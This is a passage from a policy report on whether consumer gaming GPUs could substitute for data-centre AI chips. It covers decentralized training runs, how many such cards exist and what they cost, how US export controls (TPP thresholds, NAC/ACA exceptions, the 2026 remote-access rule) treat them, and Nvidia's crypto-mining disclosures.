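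Another approach is to exchange data less often. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest training run of this kind so far, with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, then compressed the resulting change in the weights more than 146-fold, uploaded it and downloaded the other participants' changes. The exchange took 70 seconds on average with 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was about 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s.

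Each participant in Covenant-72B, however, needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs, so the project isn't evidence about gaming cards. At 16 bytes per weight, a full copy of the model takes 1,152 gigabytes, which is the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. Exchanging data less often helps with slow links between participants, but each participant still needs a small cluster.

The best test of smaller cards is Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that Avraham and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. They split it into seven pipeline stages, with several GPUs running copies of each stage. To save bandwidth, they designed the network so that activations passed between stages at about a hundredth of their usual size, with no loss in the transfer itself. Copies of the same stage averaged their weights instead of their gradients. They averaged 5% of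 the weights in the background every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. One ordinary layer block of this size holds about 10 gigabits of weights, and averaging 5% at a time reduced each exchange to about half a gigabit.

Outsiders contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second and reached 24% of the combined peak speed of its GPUs during its best stretch. Per unit of peak speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. This efficiency is much better than older estimates of internet training would suggest, and it makes the 20% row of the table achievable for a model of this size.

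The run depended less on home gaming PCs than its description as "predominantly consumer GPUs" implies. Of the contributed machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre GPU. By late June, only about 40% of the connected machines had one of the two gaming cards. Half the machines had more than about 500 gigabytes of system memory, while a gaming PC typically has 32 or 64, so many were probably rented servers. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which provided about 30% of the total computing power, and kept four more machines in each of the other stages.

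Those company-run stages reached 36% to 39% of peak speed. The stages that relied on outsiders reached 19% to 22%, partly because Pluralis deliberately kept spare capacity in them in case machines left. Slower responses probably account for some of the remaining difference. Machines with the longest network delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have weaker GPUs. Bandwidth beyond the required 200 Mbit/s made no difference.

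The quality of the result is harder to judge. Training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, which shows that dropouts and unequal machines did little harm. But the comparison run stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and it used the same compression, so it doesn't show how compression affected the result. In a smaller test with a model of about 1 billion weights, the compressed version matched ordinary data-parallel training, though only over about 10,000 steps.

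| Run | Model | GPUs | Links | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Subspace Networks test | 8 billion weights | 64 L4s | 60 to 350 Mbit/s | As fast as one cloud region |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 groups of eight or more B200s | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
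| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | About 60 outside GPUs at a time, 44 from Pluralis | At least 200 Mbit/s down | 24% of peak speed |

The two kinds of percentage measure different things. A GPU that spends 94.5% of its time computing may still run well below its peak speed during that time.

All these runs used far less compute than leading models. Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. About 23 H100s (three ordinary AI servers) at 40% utilisation could have done the same work in the same 40 days. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It scored close to LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, on standard tests.

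Finding volunteers is only part of the difficulty of adding more home GPUs. The last stage of Pluralis-8B limited the speed of the whole run, but the developers chose not to give it more GPUs because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart. Volunteers were also scarce, at least on the scale of a leading model. Pluralis received requests to join from only 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them.

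Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no basic technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training AI models together, and the company's own run supports this for models with several billion weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that large numbers of home computers are unlikely ever to be a feasible way to train models that are very powerful by the standards of the day. "Ever" may be too strong, given how much researchers have gained from compression since 2024. But compression doesn't reduce the arithmetic, and the best models keep growing, so the conclusion seems likely to hold for some time.

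### Small numbers of cards go further after pre-training

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, takes most of the FLOP in the runs above. Once someone has published a model's weights, other people can do a lot with a few cards.

Running a model requires memory only for the weights and some working data. Each weight takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. If about 4 gigabytes go to working data, an RTX 5090 has room for roughly 14 billion weights at 16 bits or 56 billion at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy a little.

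- Llama 3.1 8B (2024) needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and runs on one RTX 4090 or 5090.
- Google's Gemma 3 27B (2025) needs about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on either card too.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) comes with most of its weights at about 4 bits and can run in 16 gigabytes.
- Covenant-72B needs 36 gigabytes at 4 bits. Two RTX 5090s can therefore run a model that took up to 160 B200s or more to train.
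- DeepSeek-V3 (2024) has 671 billion weights and needs about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits, or at least eleven RTX 5090s.

One card is also fast enough to run a language model for one person. An RTX 5090 can read the 13.5 gigabytes of Gemma 3 27B from its memory about 130 times a second. Each new token takes one full read, so the card can generate at most about 130 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

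Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training but far fewer tokens. Lidin and colleagues pre-trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it into a chatbot on 14.8 billion. At 30% utilisation, about 870 RTX 5090s could do the pre-training arithmetic in 100 days, and about 12 could do the fine-tuning arithmetic in the same time. However, fine-tuning would need at least 36 cards to have enough memory. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens needs less than a day of arithmetic on a single card.

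Training takes less memory if the original weights stay fixed. QLoRA, a widely used method from 2023, stores the original weights at 4 bits each and trains only a small set of added weights. A model with 32 billion weights then takes 16 gigabytes, and 200 million added weights take 3.2 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. This leaves room for intermediate results on a 24-gigabyte card, as long as the training texts are fairly short. Full training of the same model would need 512 gigabytes.

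Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores, also suits scattered cards better than pre-training does. Generating the answers is often most of the work, and cards can do it without exchanging data, apart from receiving new weights from time to time. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a 200 Mbit/s link can deliver in about 11 minutes. A card can keep generating answers with slightly old weights while it waits. The machines that update the weights still need enough memory to train the model.

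*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning models too large for one home card by connecting consumer GPUs over ordinary internet links. The system compresses most of the data the GPUs exchange, while a slower process occasionally sends the full data to keep the training accurate. On specialised subjects, further pre-training and reasoning, it matched the results of uncompressed training at more than 40 times the speed. A limit on large clusters of gaming cards would therefore do little to stop people from adapting published models.

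### How much computing power do gamers own?

No public count of high-end gaming cards exists, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If people have bought about 35 million desktop graphics cards a year since the RTX 4090 came out in late 2022, and one in twenty was an RTX 4090 or 5090, then they have bought about 7 million of those two models in four years.

Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on their speed in dense 8-bit operations. In 16-bit training, an RTX 5090 has about 21% of an H100's speed and an RTX 4090 about 17%. The RTX 5090's ratio is the same for 8-bit operations with 32-bit accumulation. At an average of 19%, the 7 million cards equal about 1.3 million H100s.

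| Share of cards sold that were an RTX 4090 or 5090 | Number of cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One in fifty | 2.8 million | 0.5 million |
| One in twenty | 7 million | 1.3 million |
| One in ten | 14 million | 2.7 million |

The highest row is probably too high. VoxBooster's *PC Gaming Hardware Statistics 2026*, a secondary compilation, lists the much cheaper RTX 3060 as the most common card on the game platform Steam, with 3.99% of users. If Steam has about 150 million active users, that is about 6 million cards, and the RTX 4090 and 5090 must each be less common among gamers. The estimate also leaves out the many older and cheaper cards, which would add a good deal of theoretical speed, but most have 12 gigabytes of memory or less and would be even harder to combine.

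For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch's count of Nvidia chips leaves out gaming GPUs, so its total hardly overlaps with the estimate for high-end gaming cards. Those cards would add about 7% to the total on the middle assumption, and between 3% and 13% on the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

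Gamers' share is also shrinking. AI chip capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*. If that pace continued from 20 million, chipmakers would need only about three weeks to add as much capacity as all 7 million gaming cards provide.

Gaming cards look more important for a country that cannot buy many AI chips. Epoch AI attributes just over 5% of the world's AI computing power to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips or rented foreign ones. That is about a million H100-equivalents, in the same range as the combined power of the world's high-end gaming cards.

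### Are gaming cards cheaper than AI chips?

Aarne and Petrie write about FlexHEG, a proposed security processor that would let owners of AI chips prove how they use them. They call Nvidia's best gaming GPUs "arguably more cost effective" for AI than its data-centre GPUs. But they think nobody could easily gather enough of them to matter, because too few exist and anyone buying a large share of the supply would attract attention.

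*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. It also estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

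The RTX 5090 gives a similar result at its launch price. It costs about $9.50 per trillion FLOP/s of peak training speed, while an H100 costs $25 to $40, so the RTX 5090 provides 2.6 to 4.2 times as much peak training speed per dollar. This advantage falls to between 2 and 3.2 times if the gaming cards reach 30% utilisation and the H100s 40%.

The advantage depends heavily on the price buyers pay. At those utilisations, RTX 5090s lose their advantage over $25,000 H100s once each 5090 costs about $4,000. If the 5090s reach only 20% utilisation, that limit drops to about $2,650. Shops have often charged more than the launch price, and a buyer of thousands would probably push the price up further.

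Newer data-centre chips also narrow the gap in cost-effectiveness. A Blackwell Ultra at 40% utilisation does as much work as about 16 RTX 5090s, which together cost $32,000 at launch. If one Blackwell Ultra costs $45,000, the gaming cards are only 1.4 times as cost-effective.

Computers and electricity add to the cost of the cards. The run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 230 computers with eight gaming cards each, compared with 37 computers with eight H100s each. The gaming cards also use five times as much electricity, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $510,000 for 100 days, compared with $100,000 for the H100s. On these figures alone, the savings on electricity would make up for the higher price of H100s bought at $25,000 each after about two and a half years of continuous use.

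For a single run, renting data-centre GPUs is cheaper than buying either kind of GPU. Renting 290 H100s for 100 days at Spheron's listed price of $2.65 an hour each costs about $1.9 million, around half the purchase price of the gaming cards. Buying gaming cards would become cheaper than renting only after about nine months of constant training. Companies that can rent or buy data-centre GPUs therefore have little reason to accept the extra engineering work that gaming cards require. Nvidia's driver licence also forbids most use of GeForce cards in data centres.

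A buyer who can't legally get H100s could stockpile gaming cards instead. IAPS simulated Chinese efforts to do this up to 2035 and concluded that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. It expected better enforcement to cut that number to about a third. IAPS judged the largest scenario implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead the United States to tighten its rules. It also expected China's own AI chips to provide at least five times as much computing power as the stockpile.

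These results don't fully support the reassurance Aarne and Petrie draw from the same study. The claim that gaming cards are hard to gather holds for the largest runs. A run like Grok 4's would be very difficult to hide because it would need 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and about 920,000 RTX 5090s, roughly one in eight of the estimated 7 million high-end gaming cards in the world.

A training run like GPT-4's, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would need about 37,000 cards at 30% utilisation, roughly one in 190 of the world's stock. They would cost about $73 million at launch prices and use about 42 megawatts. IAPS likewise concluded that a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4. A government could afford many times this number of cards, and might avoid notice by spreading its purchases across many shops and resellers.

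## How do export rules separate gaming cards from AI chips?

US export rules separate gaming cards from AI chips mainly by how their maker designs and sells them. An RTX 5090 is fast enough to fall under the controls on AI chips, but it qualifies for a lighter procedure because Nvidia doesn't sell it for data centres. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has changed the rules several times since 2022. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's come from, because the factories there use American technology.

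### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The rate is the dense one, so a maker can't be caught out by the doubled figures in its own advertising. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For the cards in this comparison, Nvidia's published rates give:

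- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- RTX PRO 6000: 503.8 × 16 = 8,061
- RTX 5090: 419 × 16 = 6,704
- RTX 4090: 330.3 × 16 = 5,285

The H100 figure matches the one in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest rule.

Multiplying by bit length adjusts for chips processing shorter numbers faster. The RTX 5090 performs 419 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 6,704 at each length. Some newer chips gain proportionally more speed from shorter numbers. The National Law Review estimates a TPP of about 54,000 for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, although the chip's 16-bit speed would give only about 40,000. The difference comes from extra speed at 4 bits, which helps mostly with inference.

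TPP is easy to check against a data sheet, but it overrates gaming cards. An RTX 5090 has 42% of the TPP of an H100, twice its share in 16-bit training, because the calculation uses the card's faster rate with 16-bit sums. Requiring 32-bit sums would not change the RTX 5090's TPP, because the card runs at full speed with such sums at 4 bits. Calculating TPP only at 16 bits with 32-bit sums would give the RTX 5090 a score of 3,352 and the RTX 4090 about 2,640, both well below 4,800, the threshold above which the controls cover gaming cards.

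TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368, less than half that of the RTX 4090. But the H20 has four times the memory and memory bandwidth, and a fast NVLink connection. This makes it much better than the RTX 4090 for running a large language model across several chips.

### Why the interconnect limit went

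The first version of the rule, in October 2022, did take links into account. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure almost identical to TPP and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The RTX 4090 passed the performance threshold, but the rule didn't cover it because its only link was a PCIe connection, at about a tenth of the link threshold. Games don't need fast links between GPUs, so the link threshold was a convenient way to separate gaming cards from AI chips.

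The limit on link speed was also easy to design around. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Slower links make little difference to some kinds of training. When GPUs average the gradients of a model with 7 billion weights, each one sends about 28 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.09 seconds on an A100 and 0.14 on an A800. If each GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step at 40% of its peak speed, the arithmetic takes about 5.5 seconds, so the slower links add only about 1% to the time per step. They would slow tensor parallelism more. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

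BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the interconnect limit that October. The agency also wanted to cover less powerful data-centre chips, since buyers could make up for the lower speed by ordering more. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 TPP. That change alone would have covered many gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to control, so BIS added two more tests.

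### Performance density

The first new test divides a chip's TPP by its area:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic chips in square millimetres

The area includes memory built into the chip, but not separate memory chips in the same package. Only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or below.

The H100's chip measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. If a designer cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. To get below 5.92, the designer would have to spread each quarter over at least 669 square millimetres, more than three times its original area,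 and pay for the extra silicon. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the test is meant to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones.

Density is harder to check than TPP because makers don't always publish the area of their chips. CSET couldn't find the area for some of the chips it analysed. Density doesn't matter for gaming cards, since the 2023 rule uses only TPP for them.

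### The data-centre criterion

The other new test asks whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. The three tests together give the following results for exports to China:

| Sold for data centres? | TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| Yes | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| Yes | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
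| Yes | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |
| No | 4,800 or more | Any | Notification |
| No | Below 4,800 | Any | Nothing under these tests |

A data-centre chip that fits none of the first four rows faces none of these requirements either. If a data-centre chip fits more than one row, the strictest requirement applies. The next table applies these tests to some of Nvidia's products.

| GPU | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | Performance density | Sold for data centres? | Result under the 2023 tests |
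|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Full licence |
| L40S | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | Yes | Full licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | Yes | Full licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | Nothing |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | No | Notification |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Notification |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 378 | 9.5 | No | Nothing |

The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same chip design, AD102, and their TPP differs by only 11%. The L40S has twice as much memory and a server cooler, and Nvidia sells it for data centres, so it needs a full licence. The L4 also needs a full licence, although the RTX 5080 has nearly twice the L4's TPP and needs no export permission.

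According to CSET, BIS adopted the criterion to avoid controlling chips that nobody could easily use in a data centre to train large AI systems. To apply it, officials and lawyers look for features such as a socket for high-speed links and for mentions of data centres in data sheets and press releases. This evidence concerns how the seller designed and marketed the chip, but a buyer can still install it in a data centre. The data-centre ban in Nvidia's driver licence probably helps the company argue that it doesn't market GeForce cards for that purpose, but the cards still work there.

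The criterion is hard to apply to workstation cards. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in a workstation version with its own fans and a server version that relies on the server's airflow. Both have the same chip and the same amount of memory. Nvidia markets the server version for data centres, so at about 8,000 TPP it needs a full licence for China. The workstation version may well qualify for the notification route, but Nvidia also advertises it for AI development, and the rule doesn't specify how much such advertising makes a card a data-centre product. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* points out that BIS didn't clarify what counts as a data-centre product when it corrected the rule in 2024.

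The government has tried more measurable tests elsewhere. The 2023 rule told chip factories to ask questions when a design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory found in chips like the H100. The RTX 5090's chip has 92 billion transistors but doesn't fit that description because it uses ordinary graphics memory, as does the L40S, a data-centre card. A 2025 rule for factories presumes that an advanced chip is for data centres. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the packaged chip has no HBM and stays below a transistor limit, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* puts at 35 billion for 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A chip like the RTX 5090's would far exceed that limit, and Nvidia avoids the test only because it is on the government's list of approved designers. Since the RTX 5090 has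 the same type of memory as the L40S and falls on the same side of the transistor limits as the H100, only the maker's sales plans clearly mark it as a gaming card.

### Can an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 go to China?

Some news reports have described the RTX 4090 as banned from China and others as exempt from the ban, and Nvidia's filings help explain why. On 17 October 2023, Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirements would affect the RTX 4090 along with the A100, H100 and other chips. A week later, it reported that the government had brought the requirements into force early for several data-centre products, and the RTX 4090 wasn't among them.

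The legal text allows both cards into China under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes only chips that meet the performance limits for a full licence and are designed or marketed for data centres. For anything else, the exporter must have a purchase order and notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. The notification includes the chip's TPP and performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it. BIS then either confirms that the shipment can go ahead or tells the exporter to apply for a licence. In 2023, CSET called this an expedited licence and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would use.

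This procedure doesn't suit retail sales. According to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, each notification can list only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. Gaming cards usually go from the maker to a distributor, then to a shop, then to a buyer whose name the exporter never learns. An exporter could use the exception to sell 50 RTX 4090s directly to a Chinese film studio, but not to supply a chain of computer shops. The cards are therefore legal to export to China in principle, but almost impossible to sell there at retail. Nvidia supplies Chinese gamers with the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, slower versions that stay just below 4,800 TPP.

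The controls are considerably looser once a card is in China. A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers transfers of the same kinds of chip within the country. BIS requires a purchase order for these transfers but no notification. A Chinese studio that had imported RTX 4090s could sell them to another Chinese company a year later without telling BIS, unless the buyer fell under a separate ban, such as those on military users. The government therefore learns who the first owner is but does not track later sales.

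ACA also covers exports to about 20 other countries, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, where the 2023 rule required licences for data-centre chips. An exporter could send RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese company without getting a licence or notifying BIS. But ACA excludes any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter selling to a Vietnamese subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Baidu would therefore have to use NAC and notify BIS first.

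### Memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H20 fell just below two of the 2023 thresholds, with a total processing performance of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a performance density of 2.9 against 3.2. The rules did not test memory bandwidth, and the H20's, at 4 terabytes a second, was higher than the H100's. In April 2025, according to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the government told the company that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government granted some licences for the H20 that August.

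BIS imposed this limit by letter rather than publishing it as a general rule. Press reports put the memory bandwidth threshold at about 1,400 gigabytes a second. If that is right, and if it applies to gaming cards, the RTX 4090 is below it at 1,008 gigabytes a second and the RTX 5090 is above it at 1,792. The RTX 5090 would then need a licence, because NAC can't override a requirement of this kind. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090 D with 1,344 gigabytes a second, which suggests that it took the threshold seriously for gaming cards. The legal basis for exporting to China is therefore clearer for the RTX 4090 than for the RTX 5090.

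Adding a bandwidth limit makes sense for controlling inference, but it is less useful for separating gaming cards from AI chips, because games also need bandwidth.

In January 2026, BIS began considering some applications to export data-centre chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and check who will use them, including remotely. The Compute Law Blog gives the upper limits as 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, is within both limits, and an RTX 5090 is far below them. But the policy covers only exports from the United States, and most graphics cards ship from factories in Asia,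 so it probably has little effect on them. China also restricts imports of Nvidia chips.

### The 2026 rule on data centres

The earlier rules mainly controlled where a chip went. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and until 2026 lawyers disagreed about whether US rules forbade this. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency still collects comments. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

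An exporter now needs a licence for a covered chip if it knows that the chip is going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia and Iran. The total can come from one data centre or from several that share work over a network. The National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s or 334 B200s. By the same arithmetic, it equals:

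- 1,489 RTX PRO 6000s
- 1,790 RTX 5090s
- 2,271 RTX 4090s

The rule covers gaming cards because it applies to nearly every chip in export category 3A090, whatever its maker sells it for. Any GPU with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs to that category. The rule allows no licence exceptions unless BIS says otherwise, so the NAC and ACA exceptions don't apply. Here, an RTX 5090 in a data centre is treated the same as an H100.

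The threshold limits training much more strictly for gaming cards than for H100s. In 100 days, 758 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while 1,790 RTX 5090s at 30% perform about 10<sup>24</sup>. Both totals are far below the computation used to train a leading model. The H100s would need about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". BIS's 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has withdrawn, would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

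Cards below the performance limits seem not to count toward the total. WilmerHale describes the total as the sum over all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the technical limits for controlled chips stay the same. A foreign data centre could apparently rent a Chinese company 5,000 RTX 5080s, with a combined TPP of 18 million, and none of them would count. Each card has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so they would make a poor training cluster, but they could run many copies of a small model.

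The rule also takes little account of what the customer does with the chips. The only use it exempts is in systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, so rendering and gaming are not exempt. If a render farm in Thailand rented all of its 2,000 RTX 5090s to a Chinese animation studio, the farm's supplier would seem to need a licence if BIS regards the farm as a data centre. BIS reviews each application separately and could grant the licence, but the review would delay the studio's film.

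Enforcement depends on what sellers know. An exporter has to find out how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation until the exporter resolves the doubt. This can work for a supplier that delivers whole servers to a named building, but a wholesaler that sends RTX 5090s to shops has no data centre to ask about.

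Someone could then buy the cards from those shops and put them in a data centre for a Chinese customer. The rule would still apply, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and WilmerHale notes that the rule binds anyone who has the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it. But BIS would have no sales records leading to the buyer.

The rule may also face a court challenge. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority to control such services, but Congress hasn't passed it.

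### Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The 2026 rule also requires a licence to send covered chips to these five countries, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date and the companies involved. These reports provide a partial record of who holds which chips, but they record quantities rather than individual chips.

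WilmerHale writes that the licence requirement depends on the item and the destination, regardless of use. An RTX 5090 shipped to a shop in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a licence unless an exception applies. ACA, as it stood in late 2024, would not have applied, because it covers countries that were already under the controls and none of these five was. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that most licence exceptions are unavailable for the five countries but several remain, and it names only one, for chip manufacturing. If BIS has not extended ACA to them, a wholesaler would need a licence to send RTX 5090s to Malaysia but not to Vietnam, a strange result that BIS may not have intended.

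The requirement also covers transfers within each country, which in export law include a change of owner. Read literally, it would require a student in Jakarta to get a US licence before selling a used RTX 5090 to a neighbour. BIS seems very unlikely to enforce this, but a company that resells used cards might not want to take the risk.

Suppliers' responses have so far mainly affected data-centre hardware. The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries while they worked out how to comply.

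### Do the rules reach ordinary gaming PCs?

BIS justifies the controls by the military uses of AI, arguing that models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons of mass destruction and improve surveillance. It says it wants the rules to be as focused as possible, but companies have long complained that they aren't. Nvidia objected to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 partly on the grounds that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs.

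For now, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are the only mainstream Nvidia gaming cards that exceed 4,800 TPP, and they might make up one in twenty desktop cards sold since late 2022. In most countries, gamers who buy one won't notice the export controls.

The indirect effects on legitimate trade are harder to dismiss. When BIS collected comments on its 2022 rule, one company warned that smaller firms would either break the rules unknowingly or restrict legitimate sales to be safe. Another said that the rules affected tens of millions of items and that each had to be checked. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculations. A small exporter of computer parts still has to work out a graphics card's TPP, check whether the card's advertising mentions data centres, and find out which exceptions apply in each country.

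The objection will also get stronger over time if BIS leaves the threshold where it is. The RTX 3090 of 2020 had a TPP of about 2,270, less than half the present limit. Its 2022 successor, the RTX 4090, exceeds that limit. The TPP of Nvidia's second-best gaming card rose from about 3,120 with the RTX 4080 to 3,602 with the RTX 5080, and another increase of a third would bring it to 4,800. A much cheaper and more common card would then need a notification for each Chinese buyer, and about 2,500 of these cards would total 12 million TPP.

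## How have gaming cards been diverted to AI use?

Cryptocurrency miners were the first large group to buy gaming cards for something other than games. This wasn't strictly diversion, because nobody had forbidden it, but mining is much better documented than the use of gaming cards for AI, and it shows how much a maker knows about where its gaming cards end up.

### Mining and the SEC settlement

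Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that miners bought more than 3 million graphics cards in 2017, worth $776 million. Nvidia sold some boards specifically for mining that year and reported the revenue separately. Many miners bought GeForce cards instead, and Nvidia counted those sales as gaming. Its gaming revenue rose 52% year over year in the quarter that ended in July 2017 and 25% in the next quarter.

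The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in May 2022 that Nvidia should have disclosed how much of this growth came from mining. According to the SEC's order, Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were driving up demand for gaming cards. Nvidia had told investors how mining affected another part of its business, which gave the impression that its gaming business didn't depend much on mining. The company paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

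The SEC didn't determine how many cards went to miners. In a separate lawsuit, shareholders cite an expert estimate that Nvidia earned about $1.73 billion from mining in 2017 and 2018, $1.13 billion more than it disclosed. The US Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal in December 2024, which let the suit continue, but it didn't rule on the estimate.

Nvidia evidently knew that many gaming cards were going to miners, but it may not have known which ones. It also misjudged how long the demand would last. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, unsold cards piled up in warehouses, and gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2019 was 45% lower than a year before. During the next boom, Nvidia wrote in its filings that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs. Its finance chief estimated that mining had added between $100 million and $300 million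 to revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2021. With an estimate that rough, the company could hardly have told a regulator where a particular card was.

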